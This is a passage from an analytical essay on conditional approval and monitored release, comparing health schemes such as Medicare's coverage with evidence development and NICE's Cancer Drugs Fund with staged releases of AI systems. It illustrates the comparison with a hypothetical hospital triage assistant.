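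The full flow chart in the 2012 report has 23 endpoints for technologies that look worthwhile on average. Only 12 are plain approval, while five are approval only in research, three are approval with research and three are rejection. These are counts of possible routes, so they do not show how often each decision would be right in practice.

### Good bets that belong in a study

On the board's figures, the triage assistant gains £4 million a year on average, so it passes the first question. Testing it first was still better than releasing it immediately, because testing first was worth £16.6 million over three years and immediate release £12 million. That comparison assumed that the board could not run the test once the whole hospital group was using the assistant. If the same test would work just as well during general use, the board should release the assistant and test it at the same time.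 The three extra months of use would add £1 million, making AWR worth £17.6 million.

A promising system should not always go to everyone, even when research can continue after release. One reason here is the £8 million installation cost, which the board pays at the start under AWR, whatever the study later finds. Under OIR, the board pays it only if the assistant passes, which has a 76 per cent chance. The table gives each plan's average value over three years, in millions of pounds, and assumes that the £1 million price of the study includes any temporary equipment.

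| Plan | No installation cost | £8 million installation cost |
|---|---|---|
| Release without a study | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| Release with a study (AWR) | 17.6 | 9.6 |
| Study first, then decide (OIR) | 16.6 | 10.5 |

When the installation cost is included, OIR is best, even though AWR allows the same research. The board has a 24 per cent chance of withdrawing the assistant, so committing £8 million early carries an expected loss of £1.9 million, which exceeds the £1 million gain from earlier use. AWR is better only if installation costs less than about £4.2 million.

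Claxton and colleagues argue that costs of this kind are more common than they look, because even many treatments that need no new equipment cost more at first than they return in health. Later gains may take years to make up for the early loss. An AI tool can follow the same pattern if staff work more slowly while they learn to use it. If the hospital withdraws the tool during that period, it bears the loss and gets none of the later gain.

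### Bad bets that may deserve release

Suppose the board thinks the assistant is as likely to be bad as good. Using it would then lose £5 million a year on average, and the board should refuse it if it could learn nothing more. But suppose the main worry is that nurses will defer to the assistant when it is wrong, which only real use can reveal. Suppose also that three months of monitored use would be as informative as the earlier test.

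Those three months would cost £1.25 million in expected harm, plus £1 million for the study. The board would then keep the assistant only if the results were good, an option worth £6.9 million over the remaining two and three-quarter years. AWR is therefore worth £4.6 million more than refusal. It stops being worthwhile if the chance of a bad assistant is above about 61 per cent, or if the board has to spend £8 million on installation first.

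When a health technology looks like poor value, Claxton and colleagues accept approval with research (AWR) only if the research can't be done without approval, it is worth its cost, and the gain left after that cost exceeds the loss from approving the technology. In their 2012 report, they expect such cases to be uncommon. The most likely cases involve rare side effects, long-term outcomes and benefits that grow as clinicians gain experience.

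These cases should be rarer still for AI, because a developer can usually divide a release into small parts. If a study in one emergency department can show whether nurses defer to the assistant, the board does not need to release it in all three. Using one department would cut the expected harm during the study from £1.25 million to about £420,000. It would also make the release OIR, because patients elsewhere could not receive AI-assisted triage. A developer who says that only a full release can provide the evidence should have to explain why.

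### The same options for AI systems

AI developers have their own names for these arrangements, and the same name can refer to either a real study or a product launch with little evaluation.

| Practice | Closest category | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Closed trial with a fixed group of users | OIR | The group may be small and unusually capable |
| Shadow running beside the old system | OIR, with nobody acting on the output | Cannot show how people respond to the system |
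| Access for selected organisations | OIR if they report agreed results; otherwise a restricted approval | The organisations may not resemble later users |
| Percentage rollout | OIR while the other users wait | Can miss very rare harms |
| Full release with monitoring | AWR | Leaves no group without access |

A percentage rollout gives a new version to a small share of users and keeps the rest on the old one. In a service with 10 million users, a 1 per cent rollout reaches 100,000 people. A harm that affects one user in 10,000 would reach about ten of them, compared with 1,000 in a full release. If the developer chooses the 1 per cent at random, it can also compare them fairly with everyone else, whereas any difference between volunteers and other users might come from the sort of people who volunteer.

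In April 2026 Anthropic cited a leap in Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability and gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. This gave defenders a head start, which is a good reason to delay wider access even if the delay produces no new evidence. The restricted release did less to establish how capable the model was. Two months later, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, but could not tell how much the model helped in finding them.

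On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. According to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic had moved from restricting who could use this class of model to restricting what most people could do with it. The new restriction applied to many more people and depended on the safeguards recognising dangerous requests. Evidence from a few trusted organisations therefore could not show that it would work, so the public release needed its own monitoring.

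In November, Anthropic stopped all general releases of new frontier models. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic wanted safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. AppleInsider's *Anthropic pauses advanced AI model release to enhance safety & security* (2026) reports that the company was taking time for protection against misuse and better testing. Under the seven questions, this is a rejection for now. The company is waiting partly for evidence about its models and partly for better safeguards, which studying the models alone would not provide.

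The hold does not stop Anthropic from using the models internally. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models. Anthropic has also let outside evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that withholding a model at signs of trouble, whether by choice or under a legal duty, is one way to reduce the risk of losing control of it.

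According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Axios found staff at Anthropic and OpenAI debating whether to go further and keep future frontier models for internal use only. That would be OIR if the companies planned in advance what to learn and which results would permit release. Otherwise they would be approving the models for their own use.

Waymo has expanded its driverless taxi service by city and by type of road. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, the company found 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. That distance is enough, by Kalra and Paddock's figures, to detect a 20 per cent difference in injuries, but not in deaths. Waymo did the analysis itself and the comparison was not randomised, but modest flaws would not erase a difference this large.

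Even so, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says nobody was hurt. The company then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its city service continued, at more than half a million rides a week.

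Waymo's good crash record is compatible with its freeway pause, because an average over 270 million miles can be excellent even if the cars handle a rare situation badly, especially on roads that account for few of those miles. Because Waymo had expanded one road type at a time, it could withdraw from freeways while keeping the benefits of its city service. A developer that releases a system for every use at once may find it much harder to withdraw it from just one.

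### Does release destroy the comparison group?

To measure what a system adds, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. Claxton and colleagues warn that approving a treatment can make a randomised trial of it impossible. Doctors may think it unethical to withhold a treatment that the health service now pays for, and patients have less reason to join a trial when they can get the treatment anyway. The manufacturer also has little to gain from a trial that might count against its product.

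Popular AI tools can cause the same problem even when no one has formally approved them. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem when it repeated an experiment on experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. In the first study, in early 2025, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. The second began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and covered more than 800 tasks.

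By then, more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. Some developers who used several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while they waited.

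With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18 per cent less time on tasks and the new ones 4 per cent less, but both confidence intervals included no effect. METR thinks the true saving was probably larger, because the experiment was missing the people and tasks for which AI was most useful. For example, if one in five of the new developers' tasks was missing and AI would have cut the time for those by 60 per cent, their true saving would be about 15 per cent instead of 4.

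Popularity was probably not the only cause, since METR says that cutting pay from $150 an hour to $50 also contributed. METR also judged that the missing developers and tasks were a minority. The experiment therefore shows a comparison group shrinking, starting with the keenest users, but does not show that comparison becomes impossible. METR suggests higher pay, shorter experiments or a fixed set of tasks that participants cannot choose. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. That would stop people from holding back particular tasks, but more of them would probably refuse to join.

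A hospital group can protect the comparison more easily, because it controls who gets the assistant. It can introduce the assistant in one department at a time, in random order, and compare those departments with the ones still waiting. It should randomise whole departments instead of individual patients, because patients in the same department share a queue. With only three departments, the comparison would be rough. A national health service with 100 departments could learn far more this way at little extra cost, as long as it set the order before enthusiastic hospitals went ahead on their own.

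The comparison also has to happen early. After two years with the assistant, nurses may be out of practice at triage without it. Switching it off for a month would then make the assistant look better than it is, because the unaided nurses would do worse than they did before they had it. This is less of a problem for Waymo, because its cars still share the road with human drivers, most of whom have never depended on a driverless car.

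### Experiments on people who did not agree to them

The main ethical objection to monitored release is that it uses people as test subjects without asking them. A patient who arrives at an emergency department with chest pain does not choose how the hospital orders its queue. A pedestrian has not agreed to share the road with a driverless car. In a medical trial, by contrast, researchers normally have to explain the risks, ask for consent and let people leave.

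In their 2012 report, Claxton and colleagues consider a narrower version of this objection, about collecting AWR patients' data without their explicit consent. They reply that patients who accept a treatment approved on these terms may be implicitly agreeing to the data collection, that researchers would anonymize the data, and that ethics committees already permit large studies of this kind. They still advise asking for explicit consent where possible. This answer is reasonable for medical records, but it does not help the patient with chest pain, who accepted nothing and whose main concern is the risk of a dangerous wait.

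A better reply is that monitoring does not create that risk. If the board releases the assistant without a study, the same patients face the same errors, and nobody learns from them. When the board has good reason to release the assistant anyway, adding a study protects patients. Requiring individual consent for studies but not for ordinary launches would encourage developers to launch without studying the results.

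That reply fails when the evidence is the reason for the release. In the example where the assistant is as likely to be bad as good, the board exposes current patients to £1.25 million of expected harm so that later patients can benefit. The current patients are therefore research subjects, and the board should treat the release as research, with independent ethical review, consent where practical, and the smallest group that can answer the question.

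Defenders of early release also point out that withholding a good system harms people, but the 2012 report shows that this depends on what counts as harm. A patient whom an OIR decision leaves with standard care is worse off than they could have been, but no worse off than before. A patient whom a faulty assistant sends to the back of the queue may get worse care than the hospital already provided. Net benefit gives both losses equal weight if they are the same size. People who think causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it will want stronger evidence before release than the board's formula requires.

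Approval only in research (OIR) raises its own ethical problems. Researchers traditionally run a trial only when they do not know which treatment is better. But a payer may want a trial even when the new treatment clearly works better, because the payer does not know whether the improvement justifies the price. Claxton and colleagues argue that this can be acceptable, since uncertainty about value for money is also real uncertainty, but they warn that ethics committees may need persuading.

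They also ask whether OIR coerces patients by making a study the only way to get a better treatment. They conclude that it does not, as long as patients who decline still receive normal care, because the study is then an offer, not a threat. An AI developer meets this condition only if it keeps the old version available. If it removes the old version when the trial starts, users have to join the trial or leave the service. Employees may have no choice at all, since a nurse can hardly refuse to use the triage system that the rest of the department relies on.

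Fairness is another difficulty, because access to a study often depends on where people live. The risks of AI are also local, so patients of the first department to use a system bear them for everyone else. Choosing that department by lot is fairer than always starting with the poorest area or the one whose managers complain least, and it gives better evidence. Regular users may later benefit from what the developer learns in a trial, but somebody who visits an emergency department once in ten years probably will not.

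Nobody can get individual consent from an unconscious patient or from every pedestrian in a city. The board can reduce the problem by starting with a shadow run, which affects nobody's care, and by telling patients about the assistant and letting those who can choose ask for a nurse's own assessment. For people who cannot opt out, the decision has to rest with a body that answers to them and has the power to refuse. California's regulators used that power over Waymo's freeway service, though only after the cars had driven into the closure.

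## Whether conditional payment schemes produced the evidence

Approval with research (AWR) depends on somebody finishing the research. Without installation costs, releasing the triage assistant alongside a study was worth £17.6 million, compared with £16.6 million for testing it first. If the study never gave an answer, the board would have spent £1 million on it and would still be using an assistant that might be bad, so the release would be worth only £11 million. Release with a study is better than testing first only if the study has at least an 85 per cent chance of giving a usable answer on time. This assumes that a test before release would certainly give a usable answer, which is more plausible if the supplier earns nothing until the test is over.

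Health payers have run enough conditional schemes to give some idea of whether 85 per cent is realistic, but people who judge these schemes often fail to distinguish between starting a study, publishing results, answering the question that made the payer hesitate, and answering it early enough to affect what patients received. A scheme can produce many studies and publications and still leave the payer no better able to decide.

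### Getting a study started

Medicare has run its programme since 2005. *Coverage With Evidence Development: Where Are We Now?* (Zeitler, Gilstrap and colleagues, 2022) reviewed all 27 decisions in which Medicare had agreed to cover a treatment or test on condition that more evidence was collected. Medicare had approved at least one trial or patient registry for 23 of them. The four without one concerned oxygen at home for cluster headaches, nerve stimulation for chronic back pain, a breathing device for sleep apnoea and antibody drugs for Alzheimer's disease. The Alzheimer's decision was made only in 2022, so it was too early to call the lack of a study a failure.

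In 2011, Medicare agreed to cover home oxygen for cluster headaches, but only within an approved study, and in ten years nobody set one up. In 2021 Medicare's agency, CMS, concluded that nobody would, and left the coverage decision to its regional contractors. CMS explained that a study was hard to carry out because of the patients' characteristics and their care setting. Zeitler and colleagues add that researchers saw no genuinely open question and that no company stood to gain much from an answer. Because patients had no study to join, Medicare's conditional approval was in practice a refusal for those ten years.

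Implantable defibrillators, which shock a failing heart back into rhythm, started under very different conditions. In 2005 Medicare extended coverage to people at risk of sudden cardiac death who had not yet had a dangerous episode. Medicare's decision set out specific questions, heart specialists wanted them answered, and a few manufacturers could each expect a large new market. A national registry collected data for more than 12 years, and Medicare dropped the data collection requirement in 2018.

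A manufacturer that can afford a study may still decide it isn't worth doing. *Coverage with evidence development for medicines with insufficient evidence of clinical benefit* (Versteeg, Stam and colleagues, 2025) describes a Dutch programme that began in 2019. It covers medicines for rare diseases and medicines that European regulators have approved on incomplete evidence. The manufacturer pays for the research, and an independent institute analyses the data. Only patients who contribute data receive the medicine, so this is approval only in research (OIR).

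Dutch officials expected two medicines a year to enter the scheme. By April 2025, only six had entered or were preparing to. The national health care institute had invited the makers of four others to apply, without success. One company said that collecting data on Dutch patients was not worth the time and money, and that companies would rather wait for the results of studies the European regulator already required. A supplier selling a triage assistant to a single hospital group might likewise decide that collecting local data is not worthwhile. The board should therefore settle who will pay for the study and who will run it before agreeing to a release.

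### Results that do not answer the question

Of the 23 Medicare decisions with an approved study, 20 (87 per cent) had led to some public results by 2022. That percentage is not a reliable measure of success, because a single published result was enough for a decision to count, and some decisions had more than 30 approved studies.

Counting individual studies gives a less favourable figure. *Research Derived From Medicare's Coverage With Evidence Development Program* (Janda, Moneer and colleagues, 2025) traced 116 approved studies of 26 treatments and tests. By July 2023, researchers had reported results from 57 of them, or 49 per cent. Only 32 studies were complete, and 11 of those had no published paper. Another 14 had stopped early, and the status of 16 was unknown.

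The studies had nevertheless produced 556 papers. More than four-fifths were about cardiology, and about half came from eight registries, while the median study had produced none. Doctors seem to have found some of this research useful, since clinical guidelines cited 28 per cent of the papers from trials and over 40 per cent of those from registries. But a registry can produce dozens of papers without settling whether Medicare should pay for the treatment.

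England's Cancer Drugs Fund allows a more direct check. Since 2016, it has paid for promising cancer drugs, usually for three to five years, while the manufacturer and the NHS gather more evidence. NICE then appraises each drug again. The agreement for each drug names the uncertainties that worried NICE, so researchers can see whether the new evidence resolved them.

In *Does Participation in the UK Cancer Drugs Fund Resolve Uncertainty*, Okediji, Austin and colleagues examined 30 named uncertainties from 12 randomly chosen appraisals. By the second appraisal, the new evidence had resolved 37 per cent of the uncertainties and partly resolved 17 per cent. The other 47 per cent remained unresolved.

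These results are preliminary. The researchers, who work at NICE, expected full results by autumn 2026, but their abstract for a conference that November covers only the first 12 appraisals. Because the sample has only 30 uncertainties, the true share that the fund fully resolves could plausibly be anywhere from about 22 to 55 per cent. Even the top of that range is far below the 85 per cent that the hospital board needs, although cancer survival takes much longer to measure than triage errors.

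The count also gives every uncertainty equal weight, although resolving one major uncertainty may do more to settle a decision than resolving three minor ones. *Bridging the Uncertainty* reports that NICE still recommended 23 of the 24 drugs it reappraised between February 2022 and March 2025.

Part of the problem is that many agreements did not include plans to answer all of NICE's questions. *An Analysis of Uncertainties and Data Collection Agreements* (Trigg, Barnish and colleagues, 2023) compared the plans for 39 appraisals with the 108 key uncertainties that NICE's committees had raised. Only 17 plans covered every uncertainty raised in their appraisal, and 30 included some data that addressed none of the committee's stated concerns. Some of that data may have had other uses, but collecting it took time from NHS staff and patients.

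Trigg and colleagues suggest using value-of-information analysis to decide which data to collect. If a monitoring plan for the triage assistant recorded only response times and user satisfaction, even a large amount of data would not show whether the assistant misjudges older patients or whether nurses defer to it too readily.

Some questions also need more time than the scheme allows. The most common uncertainty in the 39 appraisals was how long patients would live. In *An Assessment of the Maturity of Cancer Survival Data*, Kang, Cairns and colleagues (2025) examined 301 of NICE's cancer appraisals from 2011 to 2023. They called survival data "highly immature" if fewer than 20 per cent of the patients who received the drug in the trial had died, and "mature" if more than half had. Only 29 per cent of the appraisals relied on mature data, while 39 per cent relied on highly immature data,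 a figure that includes appraisals in which the information was missing or unclear.

When few patients die during a trial, analysts have to guess how the survival curve will continue. Suppose that 3 per cent of the surviving patients in a trial of a drug for early-stage cancer die each year. After five years, about 14 per cent will have died. Another five years of follow-up would raise this only to about 26 per cent, so most of the curve would still be a projection.

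The data may also lack a suitable comparison. The NHS records how long cancer patients stay on each drug and how long they live. But *Improving the use of real-world evidence from managed access*, a NICE report (Claire, Adam and colleagues, 2025), explains that at the second appraisal these data typically cover only patients who received the new drug. They can show that patients live for 14 months on average, for example, but not how long similar patients would have lived on the old treatment.

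The cost-effectiveness estimates used by NICE's committees have rarely included these data. To see whether this mattered, analysts revisited 11 appraisals using survival and treatment times from NHS records, and assumed that each drug's advantage over the old treatment was the same as in the original trial. Survival was usually shorter in the NHS than in the trials. The cost of each QALY gained rose by at least 20 per cent in five cases, and roughly tripled in one. The analysts judged that the new figures would probably have influenced the committee in five of the 11 appraisals.

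That proportion is probably too high for the fund as a whole, because the analysts looked for cases in which NHS results seemed to differ from trial results. Their method also took each drug's advantage over the old treatment from the trial, so it could not detect the most worrying possibility, that this advantage is smaller in ordinary use. Even so, the NHS had paid to collect information that could have affected several decisions, and the committees made those decisions without it.

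### Answers that arrive too late

By 2022, Medicare had judged the evidence adequate, and so lifted the evidence requirement, in only four of its 27 cases. The four were defibrillators, stents for narrowed neck arteries, MRI scans for people with implanted heart devices, and blood-derived products for chronic wounds. Each took four to 12 years to reach that point.

In two more cases, home oxygen and artificial hearts, Medicare revoked its national decision and left coverage decisions to regional contractors. Neither change was a clear judgment on the treatment. Six approved trials of artificial hearts had public results, but Medicare ended the policy after 13 years because it was "no longer necessary or appropriate". The other 21 requirements were still in force, though some were recent.

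With delays like these, a study of the triage assistant would not repay its £1 million cost. A test result is worth £2.4 million for each remaining year of the assistant's three-year life, so the study would have to finish within about 31 months to be worthwhile. Hospitals usually learn within days whether an emergency patient has deteriorated, so a triage study should take much less time than a study of heart devices. Contracts, data access and staff shortages could still delay it by months.

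A fixed period does not guarantee an answer by the end of it. From 2006 to 2012, an earlier Dutch scheme funded expensive hospital medicines for four years while researchers studied their use. According to Versteeg and colleagues, 11 of the 12 medicines that reached the four-year point needed an extension, and the research did not provide enough evidence for the decisions that followed. The current programme sets a separate period for each medicine, and officials first check whether the proposed study can answer the question in that time.

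If researchers have a deadline, the payer needs one too. GAO's *National Coverage Determinations Are Generally Timely, but Improvements Are Needed* (2025), a report from the audit office of the US Congress, found that CMS met its own time limits in 44 of 53 coverage analyses. CMS has nine months to reach a decision, or 12 if it commissions outside advice. But GAO lists no time limit for approving the studies a decision requires or reviewing their findings.

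Medicare's evidence requirement for TAVR, the replacement of aortic valves through a catheter, shows how long a payment condition can last even when research is plentiful. *Lessons From TAVR For Medicare's 'Coverage With Evidence Development' Program* (Lin, Tunis and Neumann, 2026) describes TAVR as a less invasive alternative to open-heart surgery for patients with a narrowed valve. The requirement began on 1 May 2012, according to CMS's *Transcatheter Aortic Valve Replacement*. By 2022 TAVR had a few large manufacturers, stated research questions, many approved studies and published results. In all these respects it resembled the treatments for which Medicare had lifted the requirement, but the requirement for TAVR stayed in place.

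Medicare's conditional coverage of TAVR had no agreed point at which the evidence would be enough. The Alliance for Aging Research (2026), an advocacy group that opposes the way Medicare uses these conditions, complained that the TAVR registry had produced hundreds of studies, yet nobody could say what threshold would end the requirement. The group also argued that CMS had no direct access to the registry's data and could not require anyone to answer its questions by a given date.

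In June 2026, CMS proposed ending the requirement for patients with symptoms, 14 years after introducing it. It also proposed covering patients who have a severely narrowed valve but no symptoms, only if they join an approved study (Kelly, *CMS proposes Medicare coverage expansion for TAVR*, 2026). CMS had finalised a new TAVR decision by September, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ACC, STS and SCAI Issue Joint Statement on TAVR National Coverage Determination* (2026). Although the June proposal would have been more useful earlier, it was a sensible use of a conditional scheme, because it would have moved research from patients whom doctors had studied for years to patients they knew much less about.

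Medicare is also trying to get more of its evidence before it decides. Fierce Healthcare's *CMS, FDA announce new program to speed up Medicare coverage* describes RAPID, a pathway announced in 2026. While a device is still in development, CMS will work with manufacturers and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, so that studies for the FDA can also answer Medicare's questions. A hospital board could similarly ask a supplier to include older patients, or patients who speak little English, in tests the supplier already plans to run.

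### Fitting data collection into ordinary work

Zeitler and colleagues report that data collection for the defibrillator registry was never built into routine care, so hospitals had to do a lot of extra work to take part. That work gave them a strong reason to leave when Medicare stopped requiring the data in 2018.

Heart specialists want to avoid a repeat with TAVR. SCAI (2026), a society for doctors who treat the heart through catheters, joined other heart societies in asking Medicare to keep an audited national registry compulsory, even for patients to whom the evidence requirement would no longer apply. Medicare's June proposal did not explicitly require one, though the American College of Cardiology's *CMS Proposes Updates to TAVR National Coverage Determination* (2026) suggests that registries may remain a main source of data. Two of the societies run the existing registry, which has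 an 11-page form, so they have an interest in its future. Their concern is still reasonable, because a device can develop new problems after a payer is satisfied that it works.

An AI system can record its recommendations automatically, but someone still has to link each one to the patient's later diagnosis, decide whether the recommendation was wrong, and find comparable patients whom the system did not assess. If the board budgets only for the automatic records, it may end up like the Cancer Drugs Fund, with plenty of data on the new product and nothing to compare it with.

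These explanations come from few cases. Zeitler and colleagues had only six finished Medicare schemes to compare, and they found no feature that clearly predicted whether Medicare would lift the requirement or revoke its decision. Medicare lifted the requirement for four treatments, and one of them, stents for neck arteries, never had a specific research question. A clear question, a funder, a comparison group, a deadline and a convenient way to collect data should improve the odds of getting the evidence, but nobody has measured by how much.

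### Whether the evidence would have appeared anyway

A conditional scheme deserves no credit for a study, however complete and timely, if researchers would have done it anyway. Janda and colleagues could not tell how many of Medicare's 116 studies would have taken place without the programme. The defibrillator registry probably did depend on it, since hospitals had strong reasons to stop sending data once Medicare no longer asked for them. The case for crediting the Cancer Drugs Fund is weaker because its agreements typically drew on clinical trials, some of which were already under way. Such trials would usually have reported results whether or not the NHS was paying for the drug in the meantime.

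The Dutch programme is the clearest example of why a scheme should not be credited with evidence that others produced. Four medicines had left it by April 2025. Two were larotrectinib and entrectinib, cancer drugs that target a genetic change wherever in the body the tumour is. They entered by a special route because the institute did not yet have a method for judging such drugs. After 22 months they moved to normal funding, mainly because of international data. A third, a replacement for a missing hormone, left because its manufacturer stopped making it.

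The fourth was ataluren, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which progressively destroys muscle. Dutch researchers were collecting data on one group of patients while international studies continued. The European regulator had asked for further evidence when it approved the drug, and that evidence showed too little benefit. The regulator's scientific committee gave four negative opinions between September 2023 and October 2024, and the European Commission ended the drug's authorisation in March 2025. The Dutch programme took no new patients after the committee's first opinion, but existing patients could continue until April 2025 because experts were still debating the results for their group.

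So none of the four medicines left the Dutch programme because of its findings. Versteeg and colleagues, some of whom work at the institute that runs the programme, state that nobody can yet judge how useful its data are, because no medicine has completed the regular process, including the final reassessment. In April 2025 only one medicine, teduglutide, was still in the programme, and a gene therapy was in negotiation. The programme did help in another way, by limiting how many patients received ataluren while its value was in doubt.

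A conditional scheme could even reduce the evidence available at the start, if companies know they can get paid with less. After adjusting for differences between the appraisals, Kang and colleagues found that the share of cancer appraisals with highly immature survival data rose from 25 per cent before the reformed Cancer Drugs Fund to 40 per cent afterwards. NICE sent 30 per cent of the drugs with highly immature data to the fund, compared with 12 per cent of those with mature data.

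The increase was not statistically significant, though that alone is a poor reason to ignore it. A bigger problem is that drug regulators were also approving medicines on earlier evidence during this period, so the share might have risen without the fund. NICE also sent the least certain drugs to the fund, which is unsurprising because the fund was designed for them. The fund may have led companies to apply earlier, but the figures don't show that it did.

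Before agreeing to a conditional release, a buyer should therefore ask what evidence it would get by waiting. Suppose the triage assistant's supplier is already running a trial at another hospital group, with results due in six months. The board will see those results whether or not it releases the assistant now. In valuing its own monitoring, it should count only the questions the trial won't answer, such as whether its own nurses defer to the assistant too readily.

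## Whether these schemes reversed adoptions that proved bad

Monitoring the triage assistant after release protects patients only if the hospital board withdraws it when the results are bad, and the board's plan assumes that it would. Health payers have often promised to stop funding treatments that proved bad, but most reviews of their record report only the share of all treatments that kept their funding. That share doesn't show how often payers dropped bad treatments, because it also depends on how many of the treatments were bad.

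### Why a high confirmation rate proves little

Federici, Reckers-Droog and colleagues interviewed 25 decision-makers from 22 countries for *Coverage with evidence development schemes for medical devices in Europe* (2021). They found 78 recent schemes for devices in seven countries, but could establish the final decision for only 24. In 22 of those, the payer either confirmed coverage or prolonged the conditional arrangement because of problems with the data, so payers reversed coverage in at most two of the 24.

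If payers never drop a good device, then

share of all devices dropped = share that are bad × share of bad ones dropped.

Two out of 24 is about 8 per cent, which is compatible with very different records.

| Share of devices that were bad | Share of bad devices that payers dropped |
|---|---|
| 8% | 100% |
| 20% | 42% |
| 50% | 17% |

Payers stopped paying for every bad device in the top row, fewer than half in the middle row, and one in six in the bottom row. The middle row uses the hospital board's 20 per cent chance of a bad triage assistant.

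To separate these possibilities, researchers would have to identify the treatments with bad results and count how many lost their funding. This would be difficult for most of the European schemes because nobody had defined a bad result in advance. Only the Dutch programme specified how effective a device had to be and what would happen if it fell short or the data were inconclusive.

The 22 favourable decisions also include an unknown number of extensions, in which the payer kept paying because the evidence was too poor to judge. Federici and colleagues report that in France, where manufacturers run the studies, the evidence was often missing at reappraisal. The French authorities can cut a device's price for poor data, so companies at least risk losing money if a study is missing.

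Almost none of the interviewees had experience of refusing coverage at the end of a scheme. When asked to rate 13 difficulties from 0 to 5, people from countries without device schemes gave withdrawal an average of 4.5, their highest score. People from countries with device schemes gave it 3.0, their joint highest. Both groups expected withdrawal to be hard, though only 14 people rated this item.

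### Decisions on leaving the Cancer Drugs Fund

England's Cancer Drugs Fund has a fuller record, and four reviews have counted NICE's decisions on drugs leaving it. *Don't Think Twice, It's All Right* (Kang and Cairns, 2022) is an academic review that the Research Council of Norway indirectly supported. The British drug industry's trade association paid for *Comparing Outcomes Pre- and Post-Cancer Drugs Fund* (Simmons, Lilley and Lee). Consultancies produced *NICE Cancer Drug Fund Exits* (Vidisheva, van Hees and Thurgar, 2024) and *Bridging the Uncertainty* (2025), neither of which names a funder.

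| Review | Exits covered | Recommended | Not recommended, or dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simmons and colleagues | 18, up to April 2022 | 15 (83%) | 3 |
| Kang and Cairns | 24, up to August 2022 | 21 (88%) | 3 |
| Vidisheva and colleagues | 33, up to June 2024 | 29 (88%) | 4 |
| *Bridging the Uncertainty* | 24, February 2022 to March 2025 | 23 (96%) | 1 |

The four counts cover overlapping periods, so they are not independent. They agree well enough that funding does not seem to have affected them, though it may have affected the conclusions. Simmons and colleagues argue that NICE should approve more drugs outright, which would suit the companies that paid for the review.

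Favourable decisions usually rested on longer follow-up of the original trials. *NICE Reconsideration for Oncology Drugs Based on Single-Arm Trials* (Wu, Zou and Zhang, 2024) examined drugs whose trials had no comparison group. NICE had fully reappraised five of them and recommended four, after longer follow-up and NHS records gave better evidence of survival in patients like those the NHS would be paying for. It rejected the fifth because the new data left the size of the benefit uncertain and the drug was expensive for its apparent benefit. In 15 of the 33 cases Vidisheva and colleagues studied, NICE applied its rules for life-extending treatments at the end of life, which allowed a higher cost per QALY.

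Two of the four unfavourable decisions in Kang and Cairns's review came about because the company made no submission, so NICE had no case to weigh and the company in effect reversed the adoption itself. The decision on ibrutinib for a rare blood cancer is a better example of a payer acting on evidence. Kang and Cairns report that NICE's committee preferred records of 823 NHS patients to trial data on 63, remained unsure how long the drug held back the disease, and did not recommend it.

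The drugs that stayed may simply have been good. Simmons and colleagues found that, for 13 drugs, the estimated gain in life expectancy over existing treatment averaged 1.30 years when the drugs entered the fund and 1.46 when they left. But the estimate fell for six of the 13. NICE refused or narrowed its recommendation for only two of the 16 drugs that companies resubmitted, so at least four of those six must have kept their full recommendation.

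NICE may still have been right to keep these four drugs. A smaller benefit can be worth having, and a company can offer a further discount when its drug leaves the fund. These prices are confidential, so what looks like plain approval may include a large price cut. Kang and Cairns nevertheless point out that almost every decision was favourable, even though the extra data had done little to reduce the original uncertainties. They suggest that the second appraisal may serve more to check that the original decision fits the latest evidence than to give the company a last chance to make its case.

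Counting NICE's decisions can also miss reversals made by others. Olaratumab, a drug for soft-tissue cancers, lost its licence while still in the fund, after a larger trial found that it did not help patients live longer, so NICE never had to decide whether to stop paying for it.

### An attempt to withdraw Tecartus

Tecartus re-engineers a patient's own immune cells to attack mantle cell lymphoma, a rare blood cancer. The NHS began paying for it through the Cancer Drugs Fund in 2021, at a list price of £316,118 a course before any discount. By February 2026, 202 patients had received it, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Cancer* (2026).

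In December 2025 NICE published a final draft decision to stop the use of a lymphoma treatment. NICE's *Brexucabtagene autoleucel for treating relapsed or refractory mantle cell lymphoma* (2025) accepts that the treatment works. Half of the treated patients in the company's trial lived for at least 46.5 months, compared with 12.5 months in a separate study of 36 people who had the usual chemotherapy. But the trial had no comparison group, and survival among NHS patients looked worse than in the trial. NICE could not tell how large the benefit was or whether anyone was cured, and its estimates of the cost per QALY were far above the acceptable range. The draft decision did not apply to people who had already started treatment.

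Three charities and the manufacturer, Gilead, appealed. Pinches (2026), in *Drug regulator must look again at CAR T-cell treatment*, reports that the appeal panel upheld two points: NICE's committee had not been open about how it calculated the cost of delivering the treatment, and it had wrongly counted outcomes from patients who never received the treatment. In June 2026, NICE agreed to reconsider.

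The appeal delayed a reversal, but it also exposed errors in the case for one. A payer that could withdraw treatments without challenge would sometimes withdraw good ones. Once the NHS stops using a treatment, it also stops gathering data on it, according to a March 2026 question to ministers published in Parallel Parliament's *Blood Cancer* (2026).

### The British multiple sclerosis scheme

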